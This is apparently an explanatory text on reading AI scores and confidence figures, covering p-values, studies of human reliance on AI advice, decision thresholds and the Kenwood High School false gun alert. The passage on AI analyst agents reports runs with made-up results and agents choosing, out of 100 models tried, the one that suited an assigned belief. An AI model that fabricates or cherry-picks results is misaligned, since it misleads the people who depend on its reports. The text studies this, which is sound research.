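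The choice of scale affected some tasks much more than others. When the models rated how toxic a text was, their scores on the three scales agreed almost perfectly (0.95). For open-ended answers to users' questions, agreement was 0.74, and only 0.48 for the weakest model. The 0–5 scale matched people's scores most closely overall, but 0–10 did better on open-ended answers. If the insurer switches its AI judge from one scale to another, multiplying the old scores won't make them comparable with the new ones.

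### The other meaning of "significant"

In Kim and colleagues' study, a criticism was significant if a scientist thought it important. In statistics, a result is significant if its p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, even if the result is unimportant.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect and the test's assumptions were true. Suppose an insurer compares 500,000 claims filed online with 500,000 filed by phone and finds that 2.06% of the online claims and 2.00% of the phone claims are fraudulent. The p-value is about 0.03, which means that if online and phone claims were equally prone to fraud, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such comparisons. The result is statistically significant, but the difference is only 300 extra frauds in 500,000 claims.

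The smaller insurer from the earlier sections has 10,000 claims. If it found 112 frauds among 5,000 online claims and 88 among 5,000 phone claims, the gap would be eight times as wide. But the p-value would be about 0.09, which is not significant, because chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. The lack of significance doesn't show that the two kinds of claim are equally risky.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 97% chance that the effect is real. Many readers think it does, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. As with a fraud score, the chance that the effect is real depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tested ideas that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and their tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect 80% of real effects.

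| | Real effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 100 | 900 |
| Significant results | 80 (80%) | 45 (5%) |

Of the 125 significant results, 80 (64%) are real. If half of the hypotheses were true, 94% of the significant results would be real. If only one in 100 were true, 14% would be. An AI agent that tests every pairing of columns in a database is probably closer to the last case than a researcher who tests one idea with a good reason behind it.

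Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects is real. The chance that every test correctly comes out negative is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. (This matches the 64% above, the share of significant results that are real, only by coincidence.) Requiring a p-value below 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20, brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%.

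### What AI agents find in the same data

Versions of a single test are harder to count than different tests. An analyst has to decide which cases to leave out, how to measure each variable and what else to adjust for, and each choice can change the p-value. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

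Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents, using the referee data and two other datasets. In 4,946 runs, an agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own analysis and reported a p-value. A second AI system checked each run and discarded a third for faults such as made-up results. The remaining runs still reached opposite conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the agents were strongly encouraged to find support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible.

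*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports on 150 agents that ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on the same US stock trading data, and their results varied in much the same way as those of human teams had.

Merely calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' runs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect when they gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups got almost the same results in the first round, but their results had diverged by the tenth, and each agent then tended to report a model that suited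 its belief. Belief may have mattered more here because each agent could look at 100 results before choosing one.

For example, two agents each got a small negative estimate of immigration's effect from a simple model. The agent with anti-immigration views accepted it as a finding, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and adjusted for them. Both choices are defensible. Of the 160 final reports, 86% passed an AI check for major errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields also checked a sample of 40, and 78% of those passed by majority vote.

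The two camps of agents reached opposite conclusions even on shuffled data, from which the researchers had removed any link between immigration and welfare attitudes. On the real immigration data, the gap between the camps' effect estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views, but the gap in their test statistics, which determine the p-values, was about nine times the human gap. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone could afford to run many and publish the most convenient one.

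A p-value can't show this, because it applies to one fixed analysis. Miao and colleagues propose adding an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having AI agents carry out many analyses and recording all of them. By this measure, 13.5% of the human teams' reports on immigration fell among the most extreme 5% of possible results, nearly three times the share expected if analyses were chosen at random. The accuracy of the m-value depends on how well the agents' analyses represent the reasonable ones.

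### Checks for each kind of score

To find out how far it can trust an 8 from its AI judge, the insurer can have three members of the complaints team score 50 old letters without seeing the AI's scores. If the judge agrees with each person about as well as the three agree with one another, its score is roughly as useful as one more colleague's opinion. It is best to include a few letters that everyone considers bad, because an 8 means little if the judge also gives it to those.

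A written criticism is easier to check than a score, because it points to something in the text. If an AI reviewer complains that a refusal letter doesn't mention the right to appeal, the handler can look for the sentence. Judging whether the omission matters takes someone who knows what the regulator and customers expect, and a second opinion from a similar model adds little.

To interpret a p-value, the reader needs to know the practical size of the effect, how many analyses were run and what instructions the agent received. Someone with access to the data can also repeat the whole search on shuffled copies. Suppose the insurer's agent reports that claims from one postcode are significantly more often fraudulent. The insurer could shuffle the fraud labels among the claims 20 times and have the agent search each copy from scratch. If the agent reports a significant pattern in ten of the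 20 copies, where no real pattern exists, finding one in the real data has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2. A significant result from a single planned test with 80% power and a 5% level has a likelihood ratio of 16. If an idea had a one-in-ten chance of being true, the planned test would raise that chance to 64%, compared with at most about 18% for the agent's search.

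## Weighing the number against your own judgement

A claims handler who has corrected the tool's "90% likely fraudulent" to about 16% still has to consider the claim itself. The tool uses the sum claimed, the delay and the customer's history, but the handler can telephone the customer, ask for documents or recognise the name of a dishonest garage. To use both sources, the handler judges the claim without looking at the score and writes the judgement down, then looks at the score, and then works out how likely fraud is given both.

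Judging the claim before seeing the score matters because the score can affect what a handler notices. A handler who has already seen "90%" may find an ordinary muddle over dates suspicious, but that suspicion isn't independent evidence because the score caused it. Writing down the first judgement also lets the insurer track how often handlers are right on their own.

### Combining the two in odds

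Suppose the handler asks the owner of the stolen car for both sets of keys, which the tool knows nothing about. Half of the customers who invent a theft can't produce both sets, compared with one in eight of those whose car really was stolen. Missing keys are therefore four times as probable if the claim is fraudulent, a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds of fraud after the score were 9 to 49, so if a set is missing, they become

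odds of fraud = 9/49 × 4 = 36/49

probability of fraud = 36 ÷ (36 + 49) = 42%

Counting claims gives the same answer. The insurer has 464 claims a year that score 90%, of which 72 are fraudulent. If all 464 were theft claims and the handler asked for the keys each time, 36 fraudulent customers and 49 honest ones would fail to produce both sets. The other 36 fraudulent customers and 343 honest ones would produce both, so finding both sets lowers the chance of fraud to 9.5%. A check is only worth making if at least one of its possible results would change the probability.

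Often the handler has an overall impression, not a likelihood ratio. If the handler would put the chance of fraud at 7.5% without the tool, and the tool's corrected figure is 15.5%, the odds are 4 to 49 and 9 to 49. Both already include the base rate, which has odds of 1 to 49, so the handler has to divide by it once:

odds together = 4/49 × 9/49 ÷ 1/49 = 36/49

The answer is 42% again, though many people would expect something between 7.5% and 15.5%. Each of those figures is well above the base rate of 2% for a different reason, and two separate reasons for suspicion are stronger together than either is alone.

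This works only if the handler's evidence is separate from the tool's. Suppose the handler only reads the file, as the tool did, and doesn't ask for the keys. Over the whole year, the handler finds half of the fraudulent files suspicious and one in eight of the honest ones, so the likelihood ratio again seems to be 4. But the late report that makes the handler suspicious also raised the tool's score. Among claims that score 90%, the handler might find 54 of the 72 fraudulent files suspicious (75%) and 196 of the 392 honest ones (50%). Within that group, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the chance of fraud is 54 in 250, or about 22%. A handler who multiplied by 4 would count the late report twice and get 42%.

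The insurer can measure the right ratio by comparing handlers' written first judgements with the outcomes of claims that received similar scores. Without such a record, handlers can at least check whether their reason for suspicion was in the data the tool used. If it was, their estimate should stay close to the tool's figure.

### How people respond to an AI's confidence

Few people do this arithmetic, and experiments show how far short they fall. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven, and the other five had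 medium confidence.

After the advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful labels and by two points on puzzles with misleading ones. The researchers call the helpful labels calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well the labels separated right advice from wrong. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but they gave helpful and misleading labels nearly the same ratings (2.21 and 2.09).

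Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, varied only the AI's discrimination. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, could revise their own answer, and were told the correct answer. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that the AI was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one.

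| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was right less often than the others, but it helped people more than the three 66% AIs whose confidence was less informative, because its users could tell when to ignore it. People still didn't get everything they could from the best AI. Someone who followed it whenever it was right, and was right 53% of the time on the rest, would have been right about 84% of the time overall.

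Most people don't notice when an AI's confidence is systematically too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, which is no better than guessing at random.

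They still relied on the figures. They adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, 57% when it was 70%, and 70% when it was 80%, although the advice was equally good in all three groups. Their accuracy improved by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. The overconfident AI caused more overreliance (following wrong advice), and the underconfident one caused more underreliance (rejecting correct advice).

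In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised it, but their accuracy improved no more than before, by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one. Participants with the overconfident AI lost trust in its answers as well as its figures, and their adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%. They could have subtracted ten points from its figures and otherwise used it as before. With 42 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

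### When an answer replaces doubt

A chatbot usually answers without giving a probability, so readers infer its confidence from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. The answers came from three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

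The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting the wrong ones (AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest). Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were more accurate.

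However, knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants' final answers were no more accurate than the model's in those cases. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers to the same questions. They would have needed some knowledge of the subject to make use of their doubts.

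A person without that knowledge can still decline to answer, but people rarely do so once an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

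In the second experiment, people without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with access to it rated theirs at 76 and got 10% right. Other participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with access to the AI still declined to answer only 2% of the time, and they got 17% right. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with access declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without the AI. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

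Capraro told IBM Think, a company publication, that this looked more like outsourcing the judgement than taking a second opinion. The experiments can't show how often people go wrong with an AI that is usually right, and the stakes were small. They also didn't test whether a low confidence score next to the advice would have made people more willing to decline.

### When people reject good advice

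People who already have an opinion often make the opposite mistake and give their own estimate too much weight, which psychologists call advice discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible explanations. People may stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms decisions. Their 89 participants judged the direction in which dots were moving, stated their confidence, and then saw the judgement and confidence of one of seven artificial advisers. The researchers set each adviser's accuracy and confidence relative to the participant's own. For example, one adviser was 20 points more accurate than the participant, and another was equally accurate but 20 points less confident.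 A Bayesian calculation gave the best possible final answer in each round, given the information the participant had.

People adjusted to the different advisers and usually did better with advice, but they still fell well short of the benchmark. They gave their own judgement and confidence too much weight, and they often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser's overall record to the case in front of them. This was true even after the researchers told them both track records. The shortfall was particularly large with the best advisers, according to *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a summary from the lead researchers' university, Milano-Bicocca.

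Accusations seem especially hard to accept. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true. Half of the statements were lies, and several topics were close to an insurer's work, such as car accidents possibly exaggerated for a bigger payout. Participants saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict on a scale from "lie" to "truth", with more confident verdicts nearer the ends, and gave their own on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

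When the detector indicated a lie, participants' own verdicts averaged 19 points closer to "truth" than the detector's, on a 100-point scale. When it indicated the truth, their verdicts averaged only five points closer to "lie". The gap was larger when the detector was more confident of a lie. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since a person who ignored the detector and always chose the midpoint would also differ most from its most confident verdicts. But that person would differ just as much from confident verdicts of "truth", and the participants did not.

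The reluctance hurt people's performance. The accurate detector had an AUROC of 0.90 by itself, but the people who used it had only 0.76. People who used the inaccurate detector had 0.57, about the same as the 0.54 it had alone.

Outside the experiment, doubting an accusation is often sensible because the base rate of lies is low. Participants may have assumed the same was true in the experiment, and the task instructions didn't give the share of lies in the collection. A handler who distrusts every "90%" may also be right about the base rate, but should correct for it once and then take the corrected figure seriously.

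The studies may disagree about overreliance partly because of what people knew beforehand. The film experiments asked about details that few people remember, so participants had no answer of their own to defend. The people who watched the moving dots had just committed to an answer. If this explanation is right, writing down a first judgement protects a handler against overreliance but may encourage underreliance. The experiments did not test this directly.

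### Whether people and AI do better together

Human review may be called worthwhile because a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, or because they do better than either does alone. Only the second result shows that using both is more accurate than choosing one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination fell furthest short on decision tasks and did better on content-creation tasks. It tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so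 it is probably more accurate than people on more tasks now.

Radiology is a good test because radiologists are experts and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They saw the image alone, with an AI's probabilities for various diseases, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

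The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve their diagnoses on average, although seeing clinical history did. The radiologists did move their own probabilities towards the AI's. Seeing the AI's probabilities improved their diagnoses when its prediction was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were uncertain and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

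Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because a person who moves too little towards good evidence still moves in the right direction. Treating the two as independent can do harm, because it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the image is four times as likely in those who do. The shadow raises the probability from 10% to 31%. A radiologist who sees the shadow, and then treats the AI's response to it as new evidence, multiplies the odds by 4 twice and reaches 64%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a different experiment, that people gave AI advice too little weight.

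Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to use the radiologist and the AI together for many more patients. The AI in the experiment uses a method from 2019, so a current system might shift more cases to the AI.

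Other experiments show when combining a person's judgement with an AI's can be more accurate than either alone. For Li and colleagues' city photographs, the accuracy of people with AI is their unaided accuracy plus their average gain. In Steyvers and colleagues' row, the accuracy of people alone comes from earlier research on similar questions.

| Study | Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
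|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | Coloured dots, uninformative confidence | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| Li and Steyvers | Coloured dots, very informative confidence | 53% | 66% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | City photographs, calibrated confidence | 65% | 70% | about 77% |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam questions with GPT-3.5 | about 35% | 52% | 51% |
| Loconte and colleagues | Spotting lies (AUROC), accurate detector | not measured | 0.90 | 0.76 |

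In the two rows with a clear gain, people were right fairly often without help, and the AI's confidence gave them some idea of when to rely on themselves. The exam questions were too hard for most participants to correct the model. In most research, people spot lies at a rate close to chance, so the people in the last row had little to add. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a program that detected lies with 69% accuracy did no better than chance once people could adjust or overrule it.

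Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

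The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they began checking less carefully. We can't tell which from agreement alone, and mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a modest change in accuracy. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings and others almost none, so at least some were probably giving the AI too much or too little weight.

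An insurer can test its own handlers by recording the tool's score, the handler's first judgement and the final decision for each claim. The most informative claims are those where the handler overruled the tool. If handlers overrule it on 100 claims and investigators later find that they were right on 60, their review is reducing mistakes. If they were right on 40, the insurer would have made fewer mistakes by following the tool. As with the reliability table, the insurer would also have to investigate a sample of the claims it paid.

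### Adjusting the confidence to the user

If people predictably misuse accurate numbers, a designer could display different ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou proposed this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found people made more accurate final decisions in several tasks when the AI appeared more confident than it was.

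Exaggerating an AI's probability can cancel out a user's underreliance on it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a user gives its advice only half the weight it deserves. In the usual model, the user takes the square root of the odds and treats them as 2 to 1, or 67%. If the AI displays 94%, or about 16 to 1, the same user treats it as about 4 to 1, which is correct. But a user who takes the figure literally will be 94% sure of answers that are wrong one time in five.

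Nizri and colleagues tested a milder adjustment based on prospect theory, a model of how people judge risks in which they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting the researchers used for Americans, 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. They therefore displayed more extreme figures, chosen to feel close to the calibrated ones. In one experiment, 150 people saw a chance of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, people decided whether to approve loans. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts, but the extra adjustment made decisions follow them significantly more closely. Participants reported about the same trust either way. These results show how closely people followed the numbers, not how good their decisions were.

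*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a different problem, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez identified in earlier work. Even when an AI's confidence is calibrated, a rational person who trusts the AI more when its confidence is higher may never reach the best decisions. The invented table below shows how this can happen. A handler and a tool both assess the same 200 claims, giving each either a 50% or a 70% chance of fraud, and each cell shows how many of its claims proved fraudulent.

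| | Handler says 50% | Handler says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Tool displays 50% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Tool displays 70% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

A fraud-detection tool and a claims handler can both be perfectly calibrated. When either one gives 70% to 100 claims, 70 of them are fraudulent. Yet fraud can be less likely when both give 70% than when only one does, perhaps because both are reacting to the same misleading sign. In that case, a handler who already puts the chance of fraud at 70% should be less suspicious if the tool shows 70% than if it shows 50%.

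The researchers call the remedy alignment. An AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the event never becomes less likely when one confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The person's best rule is then a cut-off for each level of their own confidence, such as "if I think 50%, act when the tool is above 60%". This rule is also easier to learn. A handler with five levels of suspicion and a tool with 100 possible scores would face 500 combinations, but under perfect alignment needs only five cut-offs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that a learner's total losses from wrong decisions then no longer have to grow with the number of possible scores. Using data from two earlier experiments with people, they found that a learning algorithm could still benefit when the alignment was imperfect. The theorem concerns an algorithm that keeps exact records, and human handlers would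 probably learn more slowly.

The two proposals differ in whether the displayed number remains true. In the table above, a tool that knew the handler's first judgement could display 20%, 80%, 80% or 60%. Each figure would be a probability for a smaller reference class and would match the results for the claims that received it. An inflated 94% doesn't match the results for any group of claims, and the inflation works only if the reader doesn't know about it or can't correct for it.

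The evidence on inflating an AI's confidence is also mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people gained less from an overconfident AI than from a calibrated one, and those who learned it was overconfident started to distrust its answers as well. Fregosi and colleagues accept that distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings but warn that it could lead people to follow confident errors when the stakes are high. Li and colleagues add that whoever sets the figure may have interests of their own. An insurer could raise its fraud scores to overcome its claims handlers' reluctance to accuse customers. This might reduce its losses from fraud, but some honest customers would lose their payouts because of scores the insurer knew were too high.

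## Choosing what to do at a given probability

The stolen-car claim that the tool rated "90% likely fraudulent" has about a 16% chance of being fraudulent at this insurer. Whether the handler should pay, investigate or refuse the claim at that probability depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Deriving the threshold

The handler can act against an honest customer, which causes a loss of C1, or fail to act against a fraudulent one, which causes a loss of C2. If the probability of fraud is p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and not acting is a mistake with probability p. The expected loss is the average over many similar claims:

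expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × C1

expected loss from not acting = p × C2

Acting is better when its expected loss is smaller:

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

C1 < p × (C1 + C2)

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If the mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If failing to act is nine times as bad as acting wrongly, it is 10%.

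Say the stolen car is old and the claim is for €2,000. An investigation always finds the truth and costs €200, which the insurer recovers from the customer if the claim is fraudulent. Refusing an honest customer costs €20,000, including the hardship of losing a car, a legal dispute and the damage to the insurer's reputation. These figures are invented.

| Action | Loss if fraudulent | Loss if honest | Expected loss at 16% |
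|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | €2,000 | €0 | €320 |
| Investigate | €0 | €200 | €168 |
| Refuse | €0 | €20,000 | €16,800 |

Investigating is better than paying when the probability of fraud is above 200 ÷ 2,200, or 9%, so the handler should investigate this claim. Refusing is better than paying only when that probability is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or 91%. Even if the displayed 90% had been accurate, a handler who could only pay or refuse should have paid. As long as an investigation costs at most €200, refusing without one is never the best of the three options.

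The threshold depends on the size of the claim. For a €20,000 car, investigating makes sense above a probability of 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1%, which is below the 2% base rate. An insurer that used one cut-off for every claim would investigate too many small claims or too few large ones.

Any threshold implies how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. A threshold of 91% means that acting wrongly is ten times as bad as failing to act. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave the same ratio for criminal trials, writing that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Civil courts in many countries need only find a claim more likely true than false, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Lungu and Johnson, in Salon, compare these standards of proof with the thresholds in police software. Courts state their standards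 openly, but the public rarely sees how vendors and agencies set the software's thresholds.

### When a further check is worth its price

The handler could also gather more evidence before choosing, but a check is worth doing only if at least one possible result would change the action. In the previous section, the handler asked the customer for both sets of keys. A missing set raised the chance of fraud to 42%, and receiving both sets lowered it to 9.5%. Both figures are above the 9% threshold, so the handler should investigate either way, and asking for the keys doesn't help with this decision.

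Now suppose the insurer can search other companies' claims records. The search finds a warning sign for three quarters of fraudulent claims and for one in eight honest ones. Of the 464 claims a year that score 90%, 72 are fraudulent and 392 are honest.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 54 | 49 | 52% | Investigate |
| No warning sign | 18 | 343 | 5% | Pay |

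Without the search, the best choice is to investigate all 464 claims, which wastes €200 on each of the 392 honest ones, or €78,400 in total. With the search, the insurer wastes €9,800 investigating 49 honest claims and pays €36,000 on 18 fraudulent ones, a total of €45,800. The search therefore saves €32,600, or about €70 a claim, so it is worth buying at €20 a claim but not at €100.

The same search is worth only about €5.50 for a claim picked at random, which has a 2% chance of fraud and which the insurer would otherwise pay. The search turns up a warning sign for about one claim in seven, and that sign raises the chance of fraud to about 11%. This is only just above the threshold, so investigating saves an average of €40 on each of those claims. Checks are usually most valuable when the probability is near a threshold and the stakes are high.

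A check can also help more in one case than in another with the same probability. *Decisions* gives an exercise using the three treatments from the opening section. A clinician thinks a patient is equally likely to belong to a group in which 10% have the disease or to one in which 90% do. Without a test to identify the group, the patient's chance of having the disease is 50%, and the intermediate treatment is best, with a loss of one year of life. With such a test, the clinician would give the mild treatment in the first group and the intensive one in the second, and the average loss would fall to 0.4 years, a gain of about seven months. The test would not help a patient from a single group in which half have the disease, although that patient's probability is also 50%.

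### The alert at Kenwood High School

Software often applies a threshold to a score before anyone sees it. A person who receives an alert then knows that the score was high enough to trigger it, but not which action the threshold was meant for.

Baltimore County's public schools use a system from the company Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". This judgement about C1 and C2 is sensible when the action is to have someone look at a picture, which takes seconds. Sending armed police to a school has a much larger C1, so it needs a much higher threshold.

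The state's inspector general for education found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required police, The Baltimore Banner reported. If armed officers went to every alert, the county would be treating a missed gun as at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed response. Looking at the picture first takes very little effort and rules out most of the false alarms, so nobody has to accept that ratio, though some people might.

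The system gave its 20 October 2025 alert about the bag of Doritos a 90% confidence rating, according to the students' lawsuit as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The table combines that report with the Banner's and with the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 pm | Omnilert's monitoring team | Looked at an image, approved the alert and sent it on |
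| 7:04 | Five school staff and ten police employees | Received the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a school safety manager and a police sergeant | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 | Police | Began arriving at the school |

Officers with guns drawn then handcuffed four teenagers. The three officials responsible for deciding what to do had reviewed the alert and decided correctly within two minutes, but the police came because the principal passed the alert on through a different channel.

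Accounts of why she did so differ. The inspector general says she enlarged the image on her phone and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds, while the students' lawyers say she overrode it. She wrote to the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica report. But in the school system's timeline, the first officer responded to "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention of her doubt.

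The superintendent told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the program had done what it was supposed to do by signalling an alert for people to check. That defence is fair if the threshold was only for deciding what people should look at. But in that case, nobody outside the review team should have treated the alert as a reason to call the police. Another Maryland district, Charles County, sends its alerts only to its security team, The Baltimore Banner reported. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and training executive staff and police twice a year.

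Omnilert's system also raised no alert before a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company says the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. If so, a lower threshold would not have helped. A survivor has sued Omnilert over that shooting, and the four Kenwood students sued the company, the county and several officials in November 2026. No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

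### Who should choose

Philosophers of science have argued over a version of this problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make ethical judgments as part of doing science. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgment. For example, Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

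Jeffrey (1956) argues in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. The people who have to act can then combine those probabilities with what they would lose by being wrong. The same hypothesis can bear on many decisions, so the scientist cannot set one standard of certainty for all of them. For example, people need to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus if it is for children than if it is for animals.

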